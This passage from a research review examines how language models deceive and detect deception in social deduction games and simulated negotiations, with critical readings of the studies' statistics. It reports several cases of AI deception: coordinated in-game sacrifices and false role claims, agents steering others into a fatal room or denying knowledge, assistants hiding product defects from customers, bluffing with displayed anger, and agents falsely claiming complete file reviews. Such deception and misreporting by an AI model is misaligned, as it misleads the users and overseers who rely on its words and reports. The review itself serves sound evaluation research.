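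Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 15 models, with 72.0% of answers correct. GPT-5 scored 60.3%, and eight models scored below 50%. Random guessing would score 11%. Models were good at choosing persuasive statements, where GPT-5 scored 79.5%, and worse at answering questions about deception, where it scored 52.5%. GPT-5 scored 51.6% at working out roles.

The deception questions test both spotting lies and keeping up a disguise, so the score doesn't show which one a model is worse at. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the questions and the wrong answers, which people then checked. Writing them may have helped it recognise the right answers. A winning player's choice isn't necessarily the only good one, especially if the player won because of teammates.

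Another test suggests that the wording of an argument can mislead some models. When Song and colleagues replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 scored nearly 7% higher on voting and identifying opponents. But both scored about 5% lower on the strategy questions, perhaps because the original wording also contains useful clues.

### Whether deception is outpacing detection

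Agarwal and colleagues start from the hypothesis that language models' ability to deceive is improving faster than their ability to detect deception. *The Traitors* gives some support for this. In simulations with ten runs per model, GPT-4o deceived others more successfully than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, but was also unusually easy to deceive. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found instead that more generally capable models play both sides of Mafia better, and that performance rises more steeply with general ability for villagers than for the mafia.

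Win rates alone can't show whether models are good at deceiving or bad at detecting deception, because one side's success is the other's failure. Werewolves won 70% of the games in *WOLF*, and mafiosi won 35% in Mini-Mafia. The difference may be due more to the rules than to the models, since the villager in Mini-Mafia can always hear from a detective who knows the truth, while the villagers in *WOLF* may lose their seer on the first night.

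A fairer test is to replace one player with a stronger model, keep the other players the same, and compare how much this improves the player's lying and its detection of liars. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* comes closest by relating performance in each role to general ability. Mini-Mafia also compares models in each role, but general ability predicted performance poorly there, as Claude Sonnet 4's votes show. The evidence that deception is improving faster than detection therefore comes mainly from three models with ten runs each and from the unreliable figures in *WOLF*. It is weaker than the evidence against, though that is also limited to a single, simple version of the game.

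### The strongest models in 2026

Most of these studies used models that newer ones have overtaken. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Game Arena's Werewolf ranking in February 2026, according to The Decoder. That ranking predates the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 by months, so it does not show which model plays best now.

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) gives a more recent comparison. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, spent about $20,000 on 386 games of *Blood on the Clocktower*. In each game, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. The evil players know one another and have a leader, the Demon, who kills someone each night. The good players win if they execute the Demon.

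GPT-6 Astra came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out seven months earlier. In the Elo system, a gap of *G* points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*G*/400)),

so Astra should win about 92% of its games against Opus 4.6. This is a large improvement in a short time. But Patel's overall rating combines a model's games on both teams, so it can't show how much of Astra's lead comes from lying better and how much from seeing through lies or reasoning better about the rules.

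In one of the games Patel describes, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good player who receives information about who might be evil. The Baron, a teammate whose power works even if he is dead, privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. "I'm expendable," he wrote, especially if an Undertaker (a good player who learns the role of someone the group has executed) could confirm his role.

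The Demon made the accusation, and the good team executed the Baron. The Undertaker then confirmed that the dead player had been the Baron and concluded that the Investigator's information was real. The Demon became the most trusted player and survived until the evil team won.

The accusation worked because it was true, but the Demon lied about how it knew, claiming to be the Investigator. An evil player can name another evil player without being the Investigator, so the Undertaker's discovery confirmed the accusation but not the Demon's claimed role. The discovery was still some evidence for the role, since evil players usually protect one another.

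The strength of this evidence depends on how often the good players expect such a sacrifice. Suppose they think there is a one-in-three chance that the supposed Investigator is evil, and that a real Investigator would expose an evil player half the time. If they expect evil players to expose a teammate only 5% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers their suspicion from 33% to about 5%. If they expect it 30% of the time, their suspicion falls only to 23%. The Baron's plan relied on opponents thinking the sacrifice unlikely.

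It also required the Baron to predict what another player would learn and what the group would infer from it. The werewolf agent described earlier protected itself by voting against a teammate who had already been accused, whereas here two agents arranged the accusation in advance and sacrificed one of the pair. Experienced human players also use this tactic, so Astra may have learned it from descriptions of such games, but it still had to recognise that the Baron's death would do the team little harm.

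In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6. The good players had identified the real Demon. One of his evil teammates, who would become the new Demon if he died, joined them in calling for his execution. She added that if the game continued afterwards, they should execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. That player really was the Saint, and executing the Saint makes the evil team win immediately. Her accusation against the Demon was also true. Counting false statements would miss much of what made either plan deceptive.

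Patel chose these games because they impressed him, and he does not report how often models manage such plans. He published the results himself, and no humans played. Using one model for a whole team may also have made cooperation easier, because copies of a model are likely to understand and judge a plan in the same way.

### Comparisons with people

Few studies have tested models against people. *RogueAI* (2026) notes that in studies of social deduction games, models typically play only against each other. In its own test, one person questions two models and tries to detect deception. Two other studies compared games between models with games between people, but neither put models and people in the same game.

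Kao and colleagues compared 35 Mafia games between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to the end of a given day, without being told the players' roles, and named two suspects. It named at least one mafia member in 52% of attempts on the GPT-4o games and 59% on the human games, compared with 38% and 40% for random guessing.

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived better than people, but the difference is too small to support this. It is less than its standard error of about seven percentage points, even if each day's reading of the same game counts as a separate test. On the fourth day, when only 17 games remained, the detector did better on the GPT-4o games. Messages also differed greatly in length, averaging 110 words from GPT-4o and six from people, so one kind of transcript may have been easier for the detector to judge for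 reasons unrelated to deception.

Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, studied games of Secret Hitler and reached the opposite conclusion. Models playing fascists often revealed hidden information by accident, and on average their actions hurt their own side. The models' games were about 40% shorter than games between people. Asking models to reason step by step or giving them a memory did not help, and in some cases the fascists won less often. Llama 3.1 70B's votes matched those of expert players 59.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for simple rule-based programs. These were older models, though, and Patel's games suggest that newer ones can keep up a deception for much longer.

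Only games that mix people and models show whether a model can deceive a person who is trying to catch it. The agent trained by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, did about as well as a person in the werewolf's role, but its opponents knew which player was the agent and may have treated it differently. Rahimirad and colleagues also tested agents against people, but those agents played only the good side, so the experiment measured how well they found liars. Both studies predate GPT-6 Astra, whose results against other models do not show how well it would deceive people.

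## Whether these agents read emotions

An agent that misleads people has to predict them, but it does not have to know how they feel. Reading an opponent can mean predicting their actions, working out their beliefs and goals, or recognising their feelings. Suppose Ben has just accused Ann in a game of Werewolf, and an agent predicts that Ann will vote against him. The agent may have learned that accused players usually vote against their accuser, worked out that Ann, a villager, now thinks Ben is a werewolf, or heard anger in her voice. A correct prediction does not show which of these the agent relied on.

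Recognising a feeling correctly may also not help an agent detect deception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one player in three is a werewolf, and that under questioning werewolves sound nervous 60% of the time and villagers 30%. By Bayes' rule, a player who sounds nervous then has a 50% chance of being a werewolf, up from 33%. But if false accusations make villagers sound nervous as often as werewolves do, the chance stays at 33%, however well the agent detects nervousness.

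### What each system represents

The poker programs received only cards and bets as input, and Cicero's planner never chose a tone. None of these programs explicitly represents anyone's feelings, yet they beat strong human players. Their predictions can still reflect the effects of feelings. Cicero learned from games in which people, some of them probably angry, retaliated against players who had attacked them, so it could predict retaliation without representing the anger.

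Several newer systems deal with emotions, physical behaviour or beliefs more directly. *MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Werewolf agent that receives labels for players' faces and voices. *EQ-Negotiator* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a debt collector that labels the debtor's emotions. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a buyer that varies the emotions it displays. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that deceive through movement as well as speech. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to detect deception by reasoning about beliefs.

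| System | Input about other players | Likely actions | Beliefs and goals | Feelings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepStack, Pluribus | Bets | Yes, computed without studying the individual opponent | No | No |
| Cicero | Orders and messages | Yes | Only expected scores | No |
| Xu and colleagues' Werewolf agent | Statements and votes | No | Hidden roles | No |
| GRAIL | Teams, votes, quest results and chat | No | Hidden roles | No |
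| MultiMind | Speech, facial expression and tone of voice | No | Who suspects whom | Eight labels each for face and voice |
| Agents in *Lies We Can See* | Game images, positions and chat | No | In some versions | No |
| AVCORP detectors | Game history and statements | No | Roles, beliefs and what suspects want others to believe | No |
| EQ-Negotiator | The debtor's messages | No | No | Seven labels |
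| EvoEmo | The seller's messages and prices | No | No | Only the emotion it displays itself |

The table lists only what each design represents explicitly. A language model can recognise anger in a message without being told to look for it. GPT-6 Astra may have done so in its *Blood on the Clocktower* games, but its wins are not evidence that it did. Its opponents in those games were other models.

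### Faces and voices in Werewolf

MultiMind plays One Night Ultimate Werewolf, which has a single night followed by a discussion and one vote. One player is the werewolf and the other four are villagers with special roles. A language model reduces each statement to short records, such as "Ann accuses Ben of being the werewolf". When a person plays, a camera and a microphone record them, and two recognition models classify their face and voice as happy, sad, neutral, angry, surprised, disgusted, afraid or other.

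A small neural network uses these records and labels to estimate how likely each player is to think that each of the others is the werewolf. MultiMind therefore uses emotions as evidence of what players believe. For example, if angry accusers usually mean what they say, the network can learn to treat an angry accusation as a sign of real suspicion.

The agent then tries messages that combine up to three claims with a facial expression and a tone of voice. For each one, the network predicts how much the other players would suspect the agent, and the agent picks the message with the lowest total suspicion. It has no face or voice, so the chosen emotions appear as written labels next to its message.

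In 400 games between randomly mixed agents, MultiMind won 70.9% of the time as a werewolf and 44.4% as a villager. The best results among the other agents were 67.1% and 37.2%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the emotional cues, the network predicted suspicion less accurately, but the agent's win rate fell only slightly and stayed above 60% against each of the four other agents. With 40 games per opponent, each win rate has a standard error of about eight points, so a small drop could be due to chance. Letting the agent search 500 combinations instead of 200 made a much clearer difference, raising its win rate against the simplest opponent from 51% to 66%.

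The test without emotional cues also involved no real faces or voices. All the players were language models, and each labeled its own statements with emotions such as "angry". The models selected these signals, whereas a person's voice may reveal something they would rather hide. The test therefore measured the value of an extra written signal.

The only evidence about real expressions comes from videos of human games, where removing the labels also worsened the network's predictions of suspicion. Zhang and colleagues used 184 of these games for training and 15 for checking. Where the recordings had no notes on whom a player suspected, they had GPT-4o fill the gaps from the game record, so the network learned partly from another model's estimates.

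Eight volunteers also played ten games each, with four agents in every game. MultiMind won 42.2% of its games, compared with 40.6% for the best of the other agents and 40.0% for the volunteers. If the agents shared the 320 agent seats evenly, each had 64, so MultiMind's lead over the next agent was about one game. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for MultiMind against these people without access to their faces or voices.

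The human recordings come from *Werewolf Among Us* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 199 games with 26,647 remarks. Annotators marked which of six persuasion strategies, such as accusing someone, defending oneself or citing evidence, each remark used. Lai and colleagues then trained models to recognise these strategies from the words alone or from the words and video.

Adding video raised the average F-score by 0.2 to 2.2 points out of 100, depending on the language model and the source of the recordings. Lai and colleagues saw larger gains for accusations, questions and calls for action, and suggest that players often point, raise a hand or turn their heads when they make such remarks. The gain probably comes from gestures, because the video model had been trained to recognise human actions in general and they did not retrain it on faces. They did not try to predict what players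 felt or whether they were lying, and they left tone of voice to later work.

### Deceiving through movement

Ahn and colleagues built a three-dimensional version of *Among Us* in *Minecraft*, with two impostors and six crewmates. The agents see images of the game, walk around, carry out tasks and discuss suspects in written meetings. "Non-verbal" deception here means behaviour such as pretending to do a task or following a victim. The characters have fixed faces and no voices, so they give no emotional cues.

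Ahn and colleagues listed 23 kinds of deceptive act, 11 of them non-verbal, and had a language model label them in 192 games. Impostors won more often in games where they checked for witnesses before killing (a correlation of 0.43), fled afterwards (0.41) or left a body unreported (0.27). The highest correlation for a verbal act was 0.21, for turning a target's own words against them. They conclude that non-verbal deception contributes more to winning than verbal deception. But impostors can win by killing crewmates, so an impostor who kills more often will win more and record more of these acts, even if nobody is deceived. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the labelled behaviour may be competent play.

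Pretending to do a task is a better test, since it has little purpose except to look innocent. In the 192 games, it was almost unrelated to winning (correlation −0.07). In a second experiment, models that pretended more often also won more often (correlation 0.72). But that correlation is based on only six models, chosen because they were the three best and three worst impostors out of 12, and choosing extremes tends to exaggerate it.

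They also varied what the agents could perceive. With only a first-person view, impostors made no kills in ten games. With a full written description of everyone's position but no images, the agents could not keep a game going properly either. Sight clearly mattered, but for finding other players and judging what was happening nearby rather than for reading emotions.

Even tracking beliefs did not clearly help impostors win. Some impostors had only a log of recent events, while others had a second language model that kept an explicit record of beliefs player by player. Impostors with the plain log tended to win more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

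### Training a detector on beliefs

Saad and colleagues had language models generate 250 games of a simplified *Avalon* with three good and two evil players. After each round, one of the good players, the Investigator, writes out its reasoning about each of the other players. It gives the best case for that player being good and for being evil, rates its suspicion from minimal to extreme, and describes what the player believes. For strong suspects, it also states what the suspect wants others to believe. The reasoning has no separate entry for feelings. In one example, after two players fail a quest together, one of them gives an evasive answer, and the Investigator infers that this player expects the ambiguity to delay an accusation.

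The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on this reasoning and tested it on 25 games held back from training. Guessing would identify both evil players in about one game in six.

| Detector | Games in which it named exactly the two evil players |
| --- | --- |
| Best trained version of Qwen3-8B | 18 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 of 25 |
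| Untrained Qwen3-8B with the same prompt | 12 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 25 |

The small model's improvement is impressive, but it had an advantage over the larger models because the test games came from the same generating process as its training games. On 20 games between people, the best version's average F-score over all rounds was 0.58, up from 0.43 before training. At the end of the game, it named both evil players and no one else in 35% of these games, up from 20%. Other trained versions got between 20% and 47%, and some did worse than the untrained model.

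Every trained version learned the complete reasoning, so the results cannot show whether the parts about beliefs helped or whether the model only needed practice at naming evil players. Saad and colleagues also note that the generated conversations may lack the hesitations and emotional cues of human deception. If so, a detector trained on them has had little chance to learn what those cues mean.

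### Displaying emotion to win concessions

An agent can exploit emotions without recognising anyone's. In 2011 Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch had people negotiate over several issues with an agent they knew was a computer program. The agent expressed anger, happiness or no emotion, either through a face on the screen or in text. People conceded more to the angry agent than to the happy one, and it made no difference whether they saw the anger in a face or read it.

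Later experiments by the same group, published with Stephen Read in 2014, help to explain this. People responded worse to a smile from a competitive counterpart than to one from a cooperative counterpart, so they were interpreting the expression in light of what the counterpart had done. Written statements of the judgement behind an emotion, for example that the situation was bad for the counterpart's goals, affected people's decisions as much as the facial expression did. People apparently used the displays to infer what the agent wanted. In these experiments, the program only had to display emotions for the humans to interpret.

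An agent's display of anger can be deceptive. If it makes a person think the agent is about to walk away when the agent would accept the current offer, the anger works as a bluff about the agent's limit.

EvoEmo chooses which emotion a language model displays when it acts as a buyer. It uses a table of probabilities for moving between seven emotions. For example, after anger, the table might give a 60% chance of more anger, 30% of a neutral tone and 10% of sadness. Before each message, the program draws the next emotion at random and adds an instruction such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's prompt. The odds depend only on the buyer's previous emotion, so they are the same whether the seller has just apologised or insulted the buyer. The language model does read the seller's message when it writes its reply, but the emotion has already been chosen by then.

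The program finds good tables by a process modelled on evolution. It tries out many tables in negotiations and gives each one the score

savings / (1 + log(number of rounds)),

or zero if there is no deal. It keeps the best tables, then combines and randomly alters others to produce the next generation.

Long and colleagues tested this on 20 products, with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each playing both buyer and seller. In all nine pairings, the buyer saved most with an evolved table. A fixed negative emotion also often worked better than no emotional instruction. GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust, and DeepSeek to sadness and fear, while Gemini hardly reacted to any fixed emotion. Every seller was a language model, and people may respond differently to emotional language. The researchers also tested the evolved tables on the same sellers they had used to develop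 them, so some of the savings may be specific to those models.

EQ-Negotiator does use the other side's apparent emotion. A creditor bargains with a debtor over how soon the debtor will repay a loan, and the creditor's language model labels each of the debtor's messages with one of seven emotions. A table of payoffs then determines the tone of the creditor's reply. For example, the creditor answers joy with joy and becomes more cautious after anger, disgust or fear. If at least four of the last five labels were negative, a hidden Markov model replaces the table. Such a model estimates something unobserved from a sequence of observations, in this case which mode the negotiation is in, such as cooperative or confrontational. It then picks the tone it predicts will work best.

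The labels partly describe the debtor's behavior. The prompt instructs the model to classify resistance and defensive statements as anger, not as fear or sadness, so a debtor who calmly refuses an offer may count as angry. The debtor was always GPT-4o-mini, instructed in some tests to maintain a particular emotion, so there were no human feelings to check the labels against.

With an ordinary debtor, the method raised the share of negotiations ending in agreement from 40% to 70% for Llama-7B, from 75% to 80% for DeepSeek-7B, and from 95% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini. The results were mixed against debtors with a fixed negative emotion. DeepSeek-7B improved from 50% to 75% with sad debtors but stayed at 75% with angry ones, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% to 95% with fearful ones. Long and colleagues report using 50 scenarios for each condition, but 75% of 50 is not a whole number, so it is unclear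 how many negotiations these figures are based on. Twenty per condition would fit all the percentages, but then even Llama-7B's gain would be only about two standard errors.

They conclude that emotional intelligence matters more than the size of the model. Yet GPT-4o-mini reached agreement more often without the method than either small model did with it. They also compared the full method only with no emotional guidance. A creditor given random emotion labels might have improved just as much, because any system that varies its tone may avoid getting stuck.

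The method did not remove manipulation either. GPT-5 counted cases of "false empathy", in which the creditor expressed sympathy without making a meaningful concession. With the method, DeepSeek-7B's average fell from 1.6 to 1.2 cases per negotiation, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.75 to 0.65.

### Whether winning shows emotion reading

Some people might conclude from such successes that these agents read emotions better than humans do. The argument is most convincing for games won mainly by talking, because players' feelings affect whom they trust and how they vote. Language models have learned from enormous amounts of text in which people express and describe feelings. A model that keeps beating people at such games probably uses whatever helps in their messages, including signs of anger or fear, even if no part of its design is labeled "emotion". If it beats skilled people who see the same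 messages, it may be using those signs better than they can.

This makes emotion reading plausible, but how strongly a winning record supports it depends on how often agents without the ability would also have one. Suppose we initially put the chance that an agent reads feelings better than people do at 20%. If an agent with this ability would have an 80% chance of a winning record, and one without it a 70% chance, then a winning record raises our estimate only to 22%. If the chance without the ability were only 20%, our estimate would rise to 50%. The poker programs and Cicero show that agents can often win without representing feelings. One can reply that they won through bets and moves, and that there is less room to win that way in a game decided by talk.

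In games decided by talk, however, there is little evidence that agents beat people. Xu and colleagues' trained Werewolf agent and MultiMind both did about as well as the people in their tests. GPT-6 Astra's deceptions in *Blood on the Clocktower* were more impressive, but the players it fooled were other models, and the plan to sacrifice the Baron did not depend on anyone's feelings.

An agent's success at manipulating emotions is also poor evidence that it can read them, since neither de Melo and colleagues' agent nor EvoEmo chose which emotions to display by recognising the other side's feelings.

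Emotional wording may even make these agents perform worse. Song and colleagues tested two models with neutral summaries in place of the original speeches, and both voted better. If the models had relied heavily on signs of emotion, they should have done worse. This is only weak evidence, though, because they did get worse at choosing strategies, and a summary removes much more than emotion.

### An experiment that would settle it

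A direct test would need human players and would have to measure their feelings separately from their beliefs and actions. Groups could play One Night Ultimate Werewolf over video with an agent as one of the players. Before each game, the researchers would put some people in a better or worse mood by means unrelated to their roles, such as an unexpected bonus or a tedious task. After the discussion, each person would privately report how they felt, whom they suspected and how they planned to vote. The agent and a group of human observers, given the same recordings, would estimate each person's answers. An agent that reads emotions better than people do should estimate the reported feelings more accurately than the observers, including differences in mood unrelated to the game.

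To find out whether this ability wins games, the researchers would compare versions of the same agent:

- one that receives only the transcript;
- one that also receives each player's face and voice;
- one that receives the transcript with recordings of the same players' faces and voices from a different moment.

The mismatched recordings contain as much material as the real ones but little information about what a player feels now. If the agent wins more often with the real recordings, it is using something in the players' current expressions. The mood changes would help show whether that is emotion, since an agent that tracks feelings should adjust its vote predictions when players' moods affect their votes. In a further version, the agent could receive messages rewritten in neutral language that keep every factual claim, to test how much emotion it picks up from words.

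An agent might predict votes and suspicions very well but judge feelings no better than the observers. Its wins would then have to come from something other than superior emotion reading. Or it might judge feelings better than people but win just as often with mismatched recordings, which would mean it does not need that ability to win. We could infer superior emotion reading from this agent's wins only if it judged feelings better than people and won more often with real recordings than with mismatched ones because of the emotional cues in them.

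The experiment would need about 1,570 games with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 60% would take about 390 games with each version, which is still far more than MultiMind's test without emotional cues had.

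## Whether deception in games carries over to other settings

Most of the deception described so far took place in games, but the same language models also advise customers, negotiate prices and report on their own work. Practice at hiding a role could make a model better at misleading a customer. A model that misleads other players without being told to could also be prone to mislead in general. Deception could involve the same internal activity in both settings, in which case a detector built for one would work in the other. Each possibility needs its own evidence, since a model could learn to lie well in games and still never lie to a customer.

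Models also deceive people outside games. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Smyth and colleagues in which agents had to review a set of files. In most runs the agents skipped some of the files, and in most of those runs they falsely claimed a complete review or concealed that they had skipped some. It is less clear whether a model's behaviour in games helps predict such failures.

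### Skill at hiding a role

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three games with secret roles: Werewolf, Undercover and Insider. In Undercover, four players describe the same secret word, while two others have a related word (such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner") and try not to stand out. In Insider, one player knows the word that the others are trying to guess and must hide this from them. They then tested the model on three games it had not trained on: Spyfall and Chameleon, in which one player must hide that they don't know a secret, and Resistance, in which spies secretly make missions fail.

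The model first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. It then played one seat in each game, with copies of an earlier version of itself as teammates and the larger model Gemma-3-27B playing the opposing side. It played every starting position eight times, and training raised the probability of the choices it had made in games it won. The reward depended only on the game's result, apart from a penalty for unreadable answers, so the model got no direct reward for lying or telling the truth.

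The table shows its win rates before training, after imitation, and after 180 steps of reinforcement learning. The last four rows combine all six games. Qwen3.8-27B never took part in the training.

| Games and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three trained games, against Gemma | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% |
| Three new games, against Gemma | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% |
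| Finding the hidden players, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding the hidden players, against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Playing the hidden side, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Playing the hidden side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model better at finding hidden players whichever opponent it faced. It also made the model much better at hiding from Gemma, but no better at hiding from Qwen3.8-27B. Each figure for one side comes from 360 games, so the test against Qwen could have missed a gain of about seven points, but not one as large as the 22-point gain against Gemma. He et al. suggest that the deception the model learned was adapted to its training opponent.

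The model's habit of copying its opponents shows how this could happen. Midway through training, 45% of its speeches on the hidden side were near-copies of something an opponent had said, up from 2% after imitation training. In one game of Chameleon, it repeated one player's clue and later a different player's accusation, and the group voted out an innocent player. Copying works only against opponents who don't find it suspicious.

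The improvement on new games was also fragile. The 54.4% comes from the main run at its best point. A second run of the same training was at 38.1% after the same number of steps, slightly below the rate after imitation alone. Ten further runs, with half as many games per step, ended at 45.8% on average. Training the main run for another 60 steps lowered its win rate on new games to 44.7%, and most of the loss was in hidden roles. As spies in Resistance, for example, the model fell from 52 wins in 60 games to 27.

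He and colleagues also entered their trained models in a tournament of 17 games. The gains came from games with hidden roles and, for two of the three model sizes, from bargaining, while results in the bluffing games did not change significantly. If skill at hiding a role does not reliably help a model bluff in another game, there is little reason to expect it to help much in settings less like these games.

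### Honesty after training on games

The most direct way to find out whether games make a model less honest is to train it on games that reward deception and then test it in other settings. He and colleagues did this, using AI-LieDar as the test. In AI-LieDar, the model plays an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, for example when a customer asks about a product with a faulty zipper. Across 290 conversations, GPT-6-Luna played the human and also judged whether the assistant had told the truth, told a partial lie by concealing or equivocating, or stated a falsehood.

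| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| 240 steps of reinforcement learning | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Training on games made outright falsehoods less common, but partial lies replaced them, so reinforcement learning did not make the model more truthful. The model misled the customer with an outright or partial lie in 73.8% of conversations after imitation training and in 76.1% at the end of training.

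A similar change took place in the games. Between the end of imitation and step 240, the share of hidden-side speeches containing a known falsehood fell from 13% to 7%, while the share accusing a player the model knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. An accusation such as "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious" gives the other players little to check. He and colleagues conclude that the model came to prefer deception that other players cannot refute from the game's record, and that this preference carried over to the conversations.

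The test cannot show that practice at deceiving caused the change, because the model trained on both sides of every game. To isolate the cause, the researchers would have to train one copy only on the hidden side and another only on the side that looks for hidden players. The model may also have become worse at conversation in general. After reinforcement learning it took no action on about 4% of its turns, compared with 0.1% after imitation, and a model that says too little can seem to be concealing something. Someone who counted only false statements would conclude that training on games had made the model much more honest, even though it would have misled customers about as often as before.

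### Deception without a deceptive role

Casey and colleagues designed Four Bridges to measure agents' propensity to deceive in a game whose rules, unlike those of Werewolf, do not require deception. Four agents start between four rooms, three of which contain food and one of which is the death room. One agent privately learns which room is the death room, and the others do not know that anyone has this information. The agents talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds to commit to a room. Each choice is final, and everyone sees it immediately.

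An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points. Two agents sharing a food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent loses 1 point if it is in the death room or fails to choose.

These payoffs give the informed agent an incentive to deceive. If it stays silent and each agent takes a different room, three agents score 2 and one loses 1, for a total of 5. If it warns the others, the four agents can at best split up among three rooms, so two score 2 and two score 1, for a total of 6. Honesty therefore raises the group's total, but it lowers the informed agent's expected score from 2 to 1.5 if chance decides who has to share. The informed agent can still score 2 honestly by warning the others and claiming a room before they do.

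The researchers tested eight models, each 49 times in the informed role. Three other models labelled every message without knowing who had sent it or which room was fatal. The researchers then applied fixed rules to these labels and the record of the game to put each run in a category. On a sample of 24 runs, three human annotators agreed with the categories 85% of the time on average. The table shows the number of runs in each category.

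| Informed model | Proposed the death room to another agent | Withheld the information | False statement or false offer | Mixed | Honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 13 | 34 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 19 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 22 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
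| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 | 21 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| All models | 159 | 122 | 4 | 27 | 80 |

Casey and colleagues count the first three categories as deception, so they classify 285 of 392 runs (73%) as deceptive. Rates for individual models range from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Within the Claude and GPT families, the most capable model was not the least deceptive.

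### How the definition changes the result

The 73% rests on a broad definition of deception, which includes any agent that neither shares what the others need to know nor uses it to help them. Only one of the 392 runs was classed as deceptive because of a false statement. In three more, the agent bluffed by offering to take the death room itself and then going elsewhere. If we leave out withholding and count only these four runs and those in which the agent proposed the death room to somebody else, the rate is 42%.

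The proposals can reasonably be called deceptive even though they may contain nothing false. In one run, Claude Opus 5 announced that it would take the west room and suggested a room for each of the others, including the death room for one of them. Its private notes read, "whoever takes [East] dies but that's not my problem." The suggestion looked fair because the other agents wrongly assumed that nobody knew more than they did. The informed agent used that assumption to send one of them to the death room.

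Withholding the information is less clearly deceptive. An agent that picks a room at random already knows that it may be the death room, so silence leaves it ignorant rather than mistaken about any particular room. The prompt may also have led some models to stay silent because they thought the information was confidential. The message naming the death room began with the word "PRIVATE", and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote in one run that revealing its knowledge "could be risky/against rules". But confidentiality cannot excuse proposing the death room to another agent, and a model could protect the others without revealing anything. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 13 runs by steering them towards other rooms without giving a reason.

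In a variation of the game, the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew which room was fatal, but did not say which one. By the broad definition, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. It dropped from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, but stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Yet the number of runs classed as deceptive because of a false statement rose from 1 to 42. In 39 of these, the informed agent denied having the information when asked.

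Casey and colleagues suspect that the uninformed agents pressed the informed one to identify itself, which forced it to either reveal the information or deny having it. Raising the stakes had much less effect. When the researchers told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5's rate changed substantially, falling from 100% to 76%.

Honest warnings often failed too. In the original version, at least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 81% of the runs in which the informed agent named it outright, compared with 95% of all other runs. Agents that openly doubted an honest warning went there 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those that did not. Their doubt was reasonable, since a player who wanted a food room for itself could have invented the warning. After the researchers revealed that somebody was informed, an uninformed agent entered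 the death room in only one of 229 honest runs.

### Whether the rates predict behaviour elsewhere

Four Bridges shows that models may deceive without an assigned role, but it is still a game, and every agent is prompted to maximise its score. Casey and colleagues expect the results to be relevant to real use, where agents also have goals and private information that others lack. They acknowledge that a model may give less weight to the consequences of deception when it treats the setting as a game.

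Casey and colleagues expect models to deceive less if they recognise that they are being evaluated, which would make the measured rates too low. But the rates could be too high if models think that only points are at stake. The game results alone can't show which effect is larger.

Changing only a game's story is a narrower test of carry-over. *The Secret Agenda* reports that all 38 models tested lied at least once in its game of fascists and liberals. Six of them also played a version about snails and slugs, and all six lied at least once there too, so the lying does not require political associations. But lying at least once is a low threshold, and both versions had the same incentives, so the results do not show what models do when the incentives differ.

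*The Point of No Return* (2026) compares more varied settings. It collects examples of deception by four reasoning models in a bluffing game, a maze in which the model guides someone else, investment advice, car sales and negotiations over offers. None of the prompts instructs the models to deceive, but deception is useful in all five settings. A car seller, for example, can omit or play down a defect. The same models can therefore deceive inside and outside games, although the car sales and investment advice are still simulated.

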